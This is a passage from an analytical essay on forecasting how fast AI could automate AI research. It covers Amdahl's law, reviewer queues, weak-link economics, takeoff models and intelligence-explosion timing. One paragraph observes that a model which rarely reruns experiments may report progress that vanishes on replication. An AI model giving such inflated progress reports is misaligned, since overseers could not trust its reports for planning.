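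Results from political science suggest a similar division between designing studies and choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Greenblatt, working on small AI safety projects, found that AI's poor judgment was the biggest obstacle to automating them, but could often compensate by having AI do the project much more thoroughly. This wastes effort on low-value work, which matters little when labor is cheap but more when every attempt needs a large training run.

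### How much AI workers vary

Even if AI takes over the remaining tasks, its own work may be hard to predict. The ideal evidence would be the time, cost and success of many runs by the same agent on the same research task, but such data are scarce. TasteVal comes close, because Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each problem. They found that a model's multiplier often differed by orders of magnitude between problems. Most of the uncertainty in its average came from these differences rather than from differences between repeated runs.

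The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.15 to 4.37 on seven problems, implies that the logarithm of the multiplier has a standard deviation of about 0.9 from problem to problem. Suppose a manager knows how much chip time the best expert would need for a new problem, and divides it by 2.3 to estimate how much Opus 5.5 will need. The blowup factor would have a σ of about 0.9, between the 0.7 for human developers at SiP and the 1.05 in the CESAW records. Opus 5.5 would beat the expert on about four problems in five. By this rough measure, its research is about as hard to predict as ordinary software development by people.

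Most of the variation is between problems, so running several agents at once would help less than if each run were largely a matter of luck. In the earlier model of parallel attempts, this corresponds to a large shared part S and small separate parts Eᵢ. Redwood Research had a similar experience with large software projects, where repeated runs with different prompts and settings produced surprisingly similar results. But the TasteVal evidence is indirect, because a multiplier compares a model with an expert and can be high on one problem either because the model did well or because the experts happened to do badly.

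The length of a task is also a poor guide to whether AI will finish it. Redwood expected a wide gap between the length of tasks that AI can finish half the time and the length of those it can finish 90% of the time. Suppose AI finishes 50% of tasks that take a person one working year and 90% of those that take one working day, and the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. AI would then finish 73% of tasks that take a person a month and 29% of those that take ten years.

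Progress within a single attempt can stop at any time. Jaffe and Sherburn report that 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 still improved their result after 30 of the 40 chip-hours, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. So more than half of the newer model's runs gained nothing from the last 10 chip-hours. The fixed limit makes the chip time for each attempt predictable, so the uncertainty is in how good the result will be.

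Experiments are also noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, given the results of earlier experiments in the same run. They divided each error by the typical change in score between consecutive experiments in that run. Predicting the last score again gave an average error of 0.61. To estimate the unavoidable error, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds, and calculated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. At the current rate, AI would close 90% of it by around October 2030, so for several years labs will still have to run many experiments to learn their results.

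The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure this noise, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than the variation they had found between runs. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. An AI that works this way may report steady progress that partly disappears when someone repeats the experiment, which would make its reports unreliable for setting a schedule.

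### Why the remaining work is hard to measure

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the AI abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. METR's time horizon plot shows how long a task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that AI is still improving exponentially in some areas but is weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

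As AI succeeds at longer tasks, timing people on tasks long enough to test it becomes slow and expensive. The update therefore uses estimates of how long people would take for some of its longest tasks, so errors in those estimates affect its measurements of AI. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared bias does not. At SiP, tasks estimated at 100 hours typically took about 38. If METR's estimates were too high by the same proportion, a model with a measured time horizon of 100 hours would actually have one of about 38 hours.

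Tasks that need judgment raise a different problem, because no program can grade them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these take experts' time and depend on their opinions, and the first round of TASTE showed how little experts may agree. Designing evaluations is also a normal part of AI research, so for now people have to design the tests that would show whether AI can do the rest.

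## Whether the remaining work sets the pace

Designing a new evaluation may take a researcher a day or a month. This uncertainty affects a forecast of AI progress only if the lab has to wait for the evaluation before it can improve its models further. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of the lab's research cannot proceed until the remaining work is done, as well as how unpredictable that work is.

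### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 days and its parts must be done one at a time. If AI takes over work that filled a share f of those days and does it instantly, the project takes 100 × (1 − f) days, so the team works 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If AI instead does that work s times as fast as before, the speedup is 1/((1 − f) + f/s). This is Amdahl's law, which also limited the gain in the eleven-task example.

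The speedup is 1/(1 − f), and its slope with respect to f is 1/(1 − f)², the square of the speedup. A small error in f therefore has little effect on the predicted speedup when people still do half the work, but a large effect when they do a tenth of it.

| Automated share f | Days left out of 100 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 ± 0.03 | 47 to 53 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 0.80 ± 0.03 | 17 to 23 | 4.3 to 5.9 |
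| 0.90 ± 0.03 | 7 to 13 | 7.7 to 14.3 |
| 0.96 ± 0.03 | 1 to 7 | 14.3 to 100 |

The range is six days wide in every row. A manager waiting for one project can therefore predict its finish date to within the same number of days as before, but someone forecasting how many projects the lab will finish in a year can be much less precise. This is true even if every task takes exactly as long as expected, because the uncertainty is about how much AI has automated.

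The table assumes that the error in f stays at 0.03. If a lab timed the remaining work directly and knew it to within 10%, it would also know the speedup to within about 10%, however much it had automated. Published figures are much less precise. In Anthropic's ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and did at least large pieces of the task in over 90% of it. Using 26% as f gives a speedup of 1.35, and using 90% gives 10. Neither is a good value for f, since the first leaves out Claude's help with other tasks and the second includes tasks in which people still make the decisions.

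### Waiting for review

Amdahl's law counts the time people spend on the remaining work, but not the time finished work waits for review. Suppose work arrives at random and one person reviews it all in order of arrival. Let u be the reviewer's load, the share of time they are busy, and let c be the relative spread of review times.

A new piece of work finds the reviewer busy with probability u. The review in progress then has (1 + c²)/2 average review times left to run. That is half a review if all reviews take equally long, and more if they vary, because work is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. The new piece must also wait for everything ahead of it in the queue, which adds u times the average wait, W. So W = u(1 + c²)/2 + uW, and solving for W gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

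W = u/(1 − u) × (1 + c²)/2 average review times.

| Reviewer's load | Wait if c = 0.5 | Wait if c = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 5.6 | 16.0 |
| 95% | 11.9 | 33.8 |

If reviews average one hour and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, raising the relative spread of review times from 0.5 to 1.6 lengthens the average wait from two and a half hours to about seven, although the reviewer has no more work. AI could easily raise both the load and the spread, by sending the reviewer more code and by handling the simple cases itself. To bring the wait back to two and a half hours at the higher spread, the lab would have to cut the reviewer's load to about 58%.

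While the load stays below 100%, a long queue delays work without reducing output, and a team with other things to do may hardly notice. The delay matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last, because it recurs at every step. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing and the reviewer's capacity limits output. A reviewer who was 80% busy before AI arrived can approve only 25% more work, even if the agents write three times as much.

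### Weak links

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. Economists relax this assumption with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. The mix is fixed when the elasticity is zero, but above zero a team can use more AI work to save some scarce human work, for example by running twenty rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

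In the standard formula, if AI does its share f of the work in no time and people move to whatever is left, the speedup is (1 − f) raised to the power −1/(1 − ε), where ε is the elasticity. Setting ε to zero gives Amdahl's law again.

| Elasticity ε | Speedup at f = 0.50 | Speedup at f = 0.90 | Range for f = 0.90 ± 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10 | 7.7 to 14.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 22 | 15 to 35 |
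| 0.5 | 4.0 | 100 | 59 to 204 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Substitution raises the limit but makes it harder to predict. Not knowing the elasticity harms a forecast more than being off by 0.03 on f.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the most thorough case that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In their model of the US economy, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so every task is essential. Even with an infinite amount of every other task, output would be limited by the scarce one, which they call a weak link. Charles Jones (2026) gives an example from research in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

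Jones and Tonetti fit the model to US history and project it forward, with automation speeding up the production of ideas as well as goods. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. These numbers are preliminary and depend partly on what the economists call a "heroic measurement", in which ChatGPT's Deep Research estimated which tasks industry had automated each year.

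### The last fraction of a percent

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes a similar argument about AI research. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Its forecast first estimates how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI's help or more compute. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to a vastly better one would take them 19 years, and reaching superintelligence would take another 95. The forecast then divides these times by AI speedups of 25, 250 and eventually 2,000.

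By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speedup is possible only if people still do less than 4% of the original work at their old pace. For a 250-fold speedup the limit is 0.4%, and for a 2,000-fold speedup it is 0.05%, or about one minute of a 40-hour week. According to the essay, AI research involves much more than designing and running experiments. It also includes cleaning data, building evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and new kinds of work keep appearing. Some of these jobs will surely be harder to automate than others.

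*AI 2027* answered that if AI became far better than people at choosing experiments, progress could more than double even if running the experiments still took half of researchers' time and went no faster. Better choices reduce the number of experiments a team needs, as in the earlier example with two-day experiments, and Amdahl's law doesn't account for this. The essay replies that research has too many different parts for better choices to make up for all of them, and that AI will probably acquire good judgment about experiments late. The point about judgment looks weaker now that AI designs experiments more efficiently than experts do on some problems with a clear score.

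In the comments, one of the forecast's creators accepted that it might be too optimistic, as plans usually are, but rejected the objection about bottlenecks. The essayist then conceded that the argument had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do everything a human researcher does, so no slower human work remains to hold it back.

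I think this concession settles less than it seems to.

If a milestone requires AI to do every task, its date depends on the last task AI learns, just as the ten teams' shared start date depended on the slowest team. That last task then delays the milestone instead of slowing the work that follows.

### When the bottleneck moves

A lab that sees work piling up at one step will usually do something about it. If people can't read all the new code, the lab can have AI write more tests and ask people to read only the riskier changes. In an MIT Sloan article, MIT economist Demirer similarly advises companies to look for where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

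Jones and Tonetti's own historical analysis supports this reply. They calculate that 87% of US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even with machines still improving at the old ones. By analogy, a lab gains little from speeding up coding further once it is already fast, and much more from each new kind of work that AI takes over.

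The argument is then mostly about speed. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of the weak-link model but expects automation to come sooner, and predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

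Small differences in the speed of automation have large effects. Suppose people still do half of a lab's research, and AI halves their share every year. After four years, people do about 3% of the work, and Amdahl's law gives a 32-fold speedup. If halving their share takes two years instead, the speedup is 8-fold. Nobody has measured that rate well for AI research, and it may slow down if the last tasks are also the hardest to check.

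### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much of the gain from faster coding reaches finished products. The study combined the records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on which AI tools each developer used. Autocomplete raised commits (saved changes to the code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

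Much less of this reached users. The 180% rise in commits came with a 50% rise in projects and a 30% rise in releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that human bottlenecks absorb most of the gain, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This estimate is much closer to Amdahl's law than to unlimited speedup in the table above.

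The flat usage figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have only so many hours to spend on apps, no matter how many new ones developers release. Releases are a better measure, though they may lag behind commits while teams get used to the tools. Commit counts are easy to inflate, since an agent may save its work more often than a person would.

Anthropic's code output seems to be evidence against the remaining work setting the pace. Kwa argues that the eightfold increase in merged code rules out a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of researchers' time and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, then even instant coding would let them do only twice as much research, which would need only twice as much code.

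The two findings are hard to reconcile. If the elasticity between coding and the rest of research were also 0.25, researchers would want eight times as much code only if AI had made them about 270 times as productive at coding. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding about twice as fast. Either coding substitutes for other research more easily than the GitHub data suggest, or much of the new code has little value. One commenter on Kwa's note reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. For that team, easier coding mostly led to more failed attempts, which is still useful but far from an eightfold gain.

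### Ideas that get harder to find

Older research fields have needed ever more research effort to keep up steady progress over decades, as tools improved and the easy discoveries ran out. The best-known study, by Bloom and co-authors (2020), found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, according to the summary in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds drug development to the list.

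Drug discovery is the example closest to the automation argument. Laboratories learned to screen chemical compounds far faster than before, yet the industry's output of new drugs per dollar fell. This is what Amdahl's law would predict if screening was never the slow part, since companies still had to pick the right biological target and run trials on patients. But the easy drugs may also have run out, or regulators may have asked for more evidence, and the overall decline can't separate these explanations. (A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported that AI greatly increased discoveries at a materials laboratory. MIT has since disowned the paper, so it is not evidence for either side.)

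Rising difficulty is a different problem from unpredictability. If each doubling of chip performance needs steadily more researchers, a forecaster can account for that trend. Semiconductor companies progressed steadily for decades by hiring more people, although no one could have said when a particular research problem would be solved. This favors the view that many unpredictable projects can add up to a smooth total, at least in a field whose progress comes from many separate improvements.

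### A few large innovations

It is less clear whether AI is such a field. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions had reduced the computation needed to train language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the components reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design, well short of the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate savings.

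The large gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used for training in 2023 gives a reduction by a factor of 352. The other change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. All the other innovations in the reconstruction combined reduced it by a factor of about 2.6.

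On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain, and the two changes together account for 88%. Because progress is this concentrated, averaging across innovations does little to make the total more predictable. If each innovation's contribution were independent and had a relative spread of 1.6, the total would have a relative spread of about 1.2, roughly the same as for two equal innovations. For a hundred equal innovations, it would be 0.16.

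These shares depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by 2023 standards. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the key exponent by 25% in either direction, but their total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data or many small improvements could explain the difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift existing estimates almost tenfold.

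Later progress also seems to depend less on one invention. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. None of that came from switching to the Transformer, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer.

Rare inventions can still produce smooth trends. The Transformer's advantage grew every time a lab trained a larger model, so regular increases in compute turned one invention into years of steady gains. A forecaster in 2019 could have extrapolated those gains quite well. Predicting when the next invention of that size will arrive is much harder, and labs may not recognize it when it does. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019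 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew.

If efficiency gains from new algorithms depend on scale, they should shrink when compute stops growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably compare new algorithms with ones only a few months or a year old. In an example with invented numbers, a company triples its training compute in a year, and its new algorithms look about three times as efficient as last year's. With compute held fixed, they would still look 2.5 times as efficient.

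### Compute

Scarce compute could make the remaining human work less important to the pace of progress. If automating about 90% of the work gives a labor uplift of 7.7 to 14.3, then by the rule Kwa borrowed (labor uplift to the power 0.55), research goes 3.1 to 4.3 times as fast with the same compute. The high estimate is 1.9 times the low one for labor uplift, but only 1.4 times for research speed. If labor and compute substitute for each other less easily than the rule assumes, uncertainty about the remaining human work matters even less, because researchers who have more ideas than they can test must wait for compute.

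Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. Yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if labs need their chips mainly to find better algorithms, not for the final training run. In that case, a forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would miss much of what limits progress.

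According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably went to serving customers. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the growth in research compute changes how much of it should be attributed to AI. A company has a good reason to buy its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and if Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion, AI's share falls below half.

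Whether the remaining work sets the pace affects how wide a forecast should be. Spending on chips has followed a fairly steady trend, and labs order them well in advance, so progress that depends on chips is easier to predict than progress that depends on somebody having a good idea. Chip-dependent progress would also be easier to interrupt, for instance through a shortage of power or money.

Researchers do not yet know how tight the limit is, and Chan, Winter and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, in which case labs will need more compute for experiments as their models grow. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might help them do this better.

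Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models. A lab that had to finish one such run before starting the next could complete at most four a year, however quickly its agents worked in between. Labs can avoid some of the wait by improving a model after its main training run, or by training more efficiently, but Chan, Winter and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

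## How takeoff models treat the remaining work

Takeoff models all describe the same loop, in which better AI does more of the research and more research produces better AI. At first the loop is slowed by work that AI can't do yet, such as choosing which experiments to run, and by unavoidable waits, such as a three-month training run. The models differ in how they represent this work and in whether AI ever takes over all of it.

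### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and human coders move to the remaining tasks. The model assumes that coding tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about one-third. The remaining tasks therefore hold back the whole coding effort, though less strictly than under Amdahl's law.

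*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) models how coding labor and compute determine the number of experiments a lab runs. It multiplies that number by the lab's research taste to get research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency, which increases effective compute, but each gain makes the next one harder to find. The model divides this progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until the lab has an Automated Coder (AC). In the second, AI's research taste catches up with the best human researcher's, which gives the lab a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself until it nears the limits of intelligence.

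During the coding stage, the model represents the remaining work by the shape of the S-curve. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so that AI eventually does all the coding. The model therefore counts coding as fully automated when a curve that leveled off at 100% would have reached only about 95%, and in effect skips the slow approach to the last few tasks.

A second parameter is how much faster research would go if coding took no time. This single parameter covers all the work a lab would still have to wait for, including running experiments that need chips and thinking about the results. The forecasters' 90% interval for the speedup runs from 2 to 201 times. If that uncertainty is lognormal, its σ is about 1.4, higher than the 1.2 for the novel task in the eleven-task example.

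Research taste covers most of what people do after that. The model assumes that a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI starts somewhere on this human scale and moves up as effective compute grows, replacing the weakest researchers first. The model extends the scale past the best humans, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times the median out of each experiment. Nobody has data on whether that level of taste is possible.

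The December version's date for an AC depended heavily on how the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizon. Kwa points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's taste improves. With median settings, each doubling of AI's research speedup would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. But in 38% of simulations each doubling took less time than the last, and in 17% the times shrank at least as fast as in *AI 2027*'s model, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before.

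In August 2026 the forecasters made coding uplift their preferred guide to when the AC will arrive. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, every five months in Kokotajlo's median estimate. Going from 2x, Kokotajlo's estimate of today's uplift, to 20x at the AC would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If today's uplift were 1.04x, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, it would take 8.9 doublings, or 44 months.

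The August revision also simulates the training a lab needs before it can use its software improvements in a new model. Earlier versions left this out, and including it slowed takeoff somewhat and made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters noted that they might have overlooked other similar steps.

### A model that never finishes automating

METR's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it predicts when AI will have automated research but not how fast takeoff will be afterwards. Software efficiency S improves at the rate

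(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining share, 1 − f, so the term L/(1 − f) is Amdahl's law again. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and compute help, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

In Kwa's model, the automated share follows a logistic curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. A parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. The logistic formula implies that moving from 90% to 99% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute at the low end of that range and about 24,000 times as much at the high end. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for January 2026 (fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for compute), this would take 1.4 years at the low end and 3.9 years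 at the high end.

Higher values of 1/v and β delay 99% automation the most, and the other parameters have modest effects. Even so, setting β to 0.9 moves the median date only to 2034, and raising 1/v alone delays it to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. Kwa finds that most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, although people never run out of tasks.

Compute accounts for much of that growth. Kwa's ranges put α, the exponent on labor, between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of the work multiplies labor by 100 but research by only 1.6 to 5. The rule that Kwa borrowed later in the year has an exponent of 0.55, which would multiply research by about 13. If the exponent is as low as Kwa's first range allows, even a large mistake about the remaining work has little effect on the pace of research. The model's modest sensitivity to its other parameters therefore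 shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts the exponent.

### After the last task

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that a lab has AI that can handle the entire development cycle, from posing a research question to training the next model. They ask whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Because they assume full automation, their takeoff model includes no remaining human work. The only thing that slows progress in its basic equation is that improvements get harder to find.

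Whether software progress accelerates depends on whether r, the returns to software R&D, is above 1. Eth and Davidson compared the past rate of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers and found that software progress had probably been faster. That would put r above 1, so each improvement would add enough AI labor to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next.

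Eth and Davidson treat limited compute for experiments and the length of training runs as objections. They expect both to slow progress but consider it plausible that labs could work around them, since better algorithms have let experiments and training runs use less compute in the past.

Whether AI can keep accelerating AI research without more compute depends on the choice of model. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labor substitutes for compute. In their baseline model, the two substitute easily enough for this feedback loop to continue on fixed compute. In a second model, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, they don't, and the loop stalls. A forecaster who varies only the parameters of one model leaves out what may be the larger uncertainty.

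### How feedback magnifies an error

Suppose software efficiency equals cumulative research effort raised to the power r, and AI supplies all the effort at a rate proportional to that efficiency. To double efficiency, a lab has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but AI supplies that effort twice as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

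The last column of the table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency that Chan, Winter and colleagues use.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first | Ten doublings in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 | 5.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 3.8 |
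| 1.1 | 0.94 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.85 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

A small error in r compounds because it affects every doubling. The second doubling takes 5.4 months if r is 0.8 and 4.0 months if r is 1.2, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. The tenth takes 21 months in the first case and 1.6 months in the second.

The same table also shows that an error in r matters less when feedback is fast. If r is between 1.1 and 1.3, ten doublings take between two and three years. If r is between 0.7 and 0.9, they take between 5 and 20 years. The same uncertainty in r produces a range of about ten months in the first case and nearly 15 years in the second. Fast feedback narrows the range in years because the doublings finish sooner, and in this table it also narrows the range relative to the total time. Forecasts are most uncertain when feedback is weak, or when the forecaster doesn't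 know whether it is weak or strong.

Current estimates don't settle which it is. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. One runs from 0.73 to 2.09, which in the model above puts ten doublings anywhere between 14 months and 16 years. Another starts at 0.38, and at that value they would take more than 14,000 years. (Nobody would forecast that, because labs would go on adding chips and people, which this calculation leaves out.)

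The estimates have problems that wider intervals may not capture. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from larger training runs, which would make r too high. Counting only improvements in training efficiency, and not better tools or later fine-tuning, would make r too low. Even a correct r doesn't by itself determine how quickly progress accelerates. Chan, Winter and colleagues use separate estimates for the returns to extra labor and the growing difficulty of ideas to calculate that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The simpler formula gives 82% for their r of about 1.39.

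### Uncertain parameters and smooth paths

According to their documentation, these models produce wide ranges because the forecasters vary the parameters between runs. In the AI Futures Model, they run many simulations with different parameter settings. Kwa draws each of METR's parameters independently from a triangular distribution and then solves the equations. Davidson's older Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents, gets its range from 10,000 samples of parameter values. Within any one run, no simulated lab gets stuck or gets lucky. Progress follows a smooth curve, and a second run with the same parameters would give exactly the same dates.

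A wrong parameter, like a wrong median, affects every step of a takeoff, while independent delays partly cancel out. Sampling parameters therefore gives a wide range of results even without random delays. That range would probably be too wide if some of the uncertainty came from chance differences between separate projects.

A takeoff model with a smooth growth rate can't represent a single long delay, such as when a lab makes quick progress for a year, spends eight months unable to make a new training method work, and then continues as before. A parameter draw with slow growth may give the same finishing date, but it makes progress slow from the beginning. Someone who saw the fast first year would rule out that draw and become too confident in the remaining draws.

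*AI 2027*'s takeoff model came closer to including such delays, because it could represent a problem that nobody solves for years as a very long human-only time between two milestones. But the model divides that time by the AI speedup, which assumes that AI would speed up work on such a problem as much as any other work.

*Pseudocode for the model*, an undated working draft from the GitHub account behind *AI 2027*'s simulation code, uses random durations. It creates a pool of 10,000 possible experiments and draws the time needed to design, program, run and analyze each one from lognormal distributions. Ten research teams pick from the pool. A team with a taste of 5 looks at five random experiments and does the one with the highest expected benefit relative to the time it needs. As AI improves, every stage except running gets faster.

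Even this simulation contains few unpleasant surprises. A team knows how long an experiment will take before choosing it, and when the experiment finishes, the lab gets exactly the expected benefit. Durations vary, but every blowup factor (actual time divided by estimated time) is 1. To represent the remaining work, the program would have to give each team an estimate and then draw the actual time separately.

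### Making the improvements arrive at random

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes the feedback loop of Chan, Winter and colleagues and makes the timing random. Improvements arrive one at a time, and the wait for each follows an exponential distribution, so having already waited a long time doesn't make the next improvement more likely to arrive soon. Each improvement multiplies AI capability, which shortens the expected wait for the next one. If r is above 1, capability in this idealized model reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the smooth version, but the date is uncertain even when the forecaster knows every parameter.

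The uncertainty depends on the size of the improvements. The table applies Li and colleagues' formulas to a loop with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. The smooth version reaches its limit after 16.7 months.

| Each improvement multiplies capability by | Mean time to the limit (months) | Absolute spread (months) | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 16.8 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 7.0 | 0.37 |
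| 10 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 0.65 |

A smooth curve is a good approximation when progress comes from many small improvements, because luck averages out, but not when it comes from a few large ones. Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given average, equal improvements are the most predictable, so a mixture of large and small ones would widen the spread further. The earlier evidence that the Transformer accounts for most of the measured efficiency gain up to 2023 suggests that the first row is too optimistic for some periods.

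Early waits add the most uncertainty to how long a takeoff lasts, and a slow first improvement is enough to make the whole takeoff slow. When each improvement doubles capability, the wait for the first one takes up 24% of the average time but contributes 42% of the variance, because every later wait is shorter.

As the loop speeds up, the spread of the remaining time shrinks in proportion to its average. When the remaining time averages 19 months, its standard deviation is 7 months, and when it averages 19 days, the standard deviation is 7 days. This result depends on AI speeding up all the work equally, including whatever makes the waits random.

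Watching the loop doesn't help as quickly as one might hope. By Li and colleagues' approximation, an observer who sees every doubling as it happens would need about eight of them to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5% error rate. On average the eighth arrives in month 17 of 19. (The approximation works best for small improvements, so eight is only a rough figure.)

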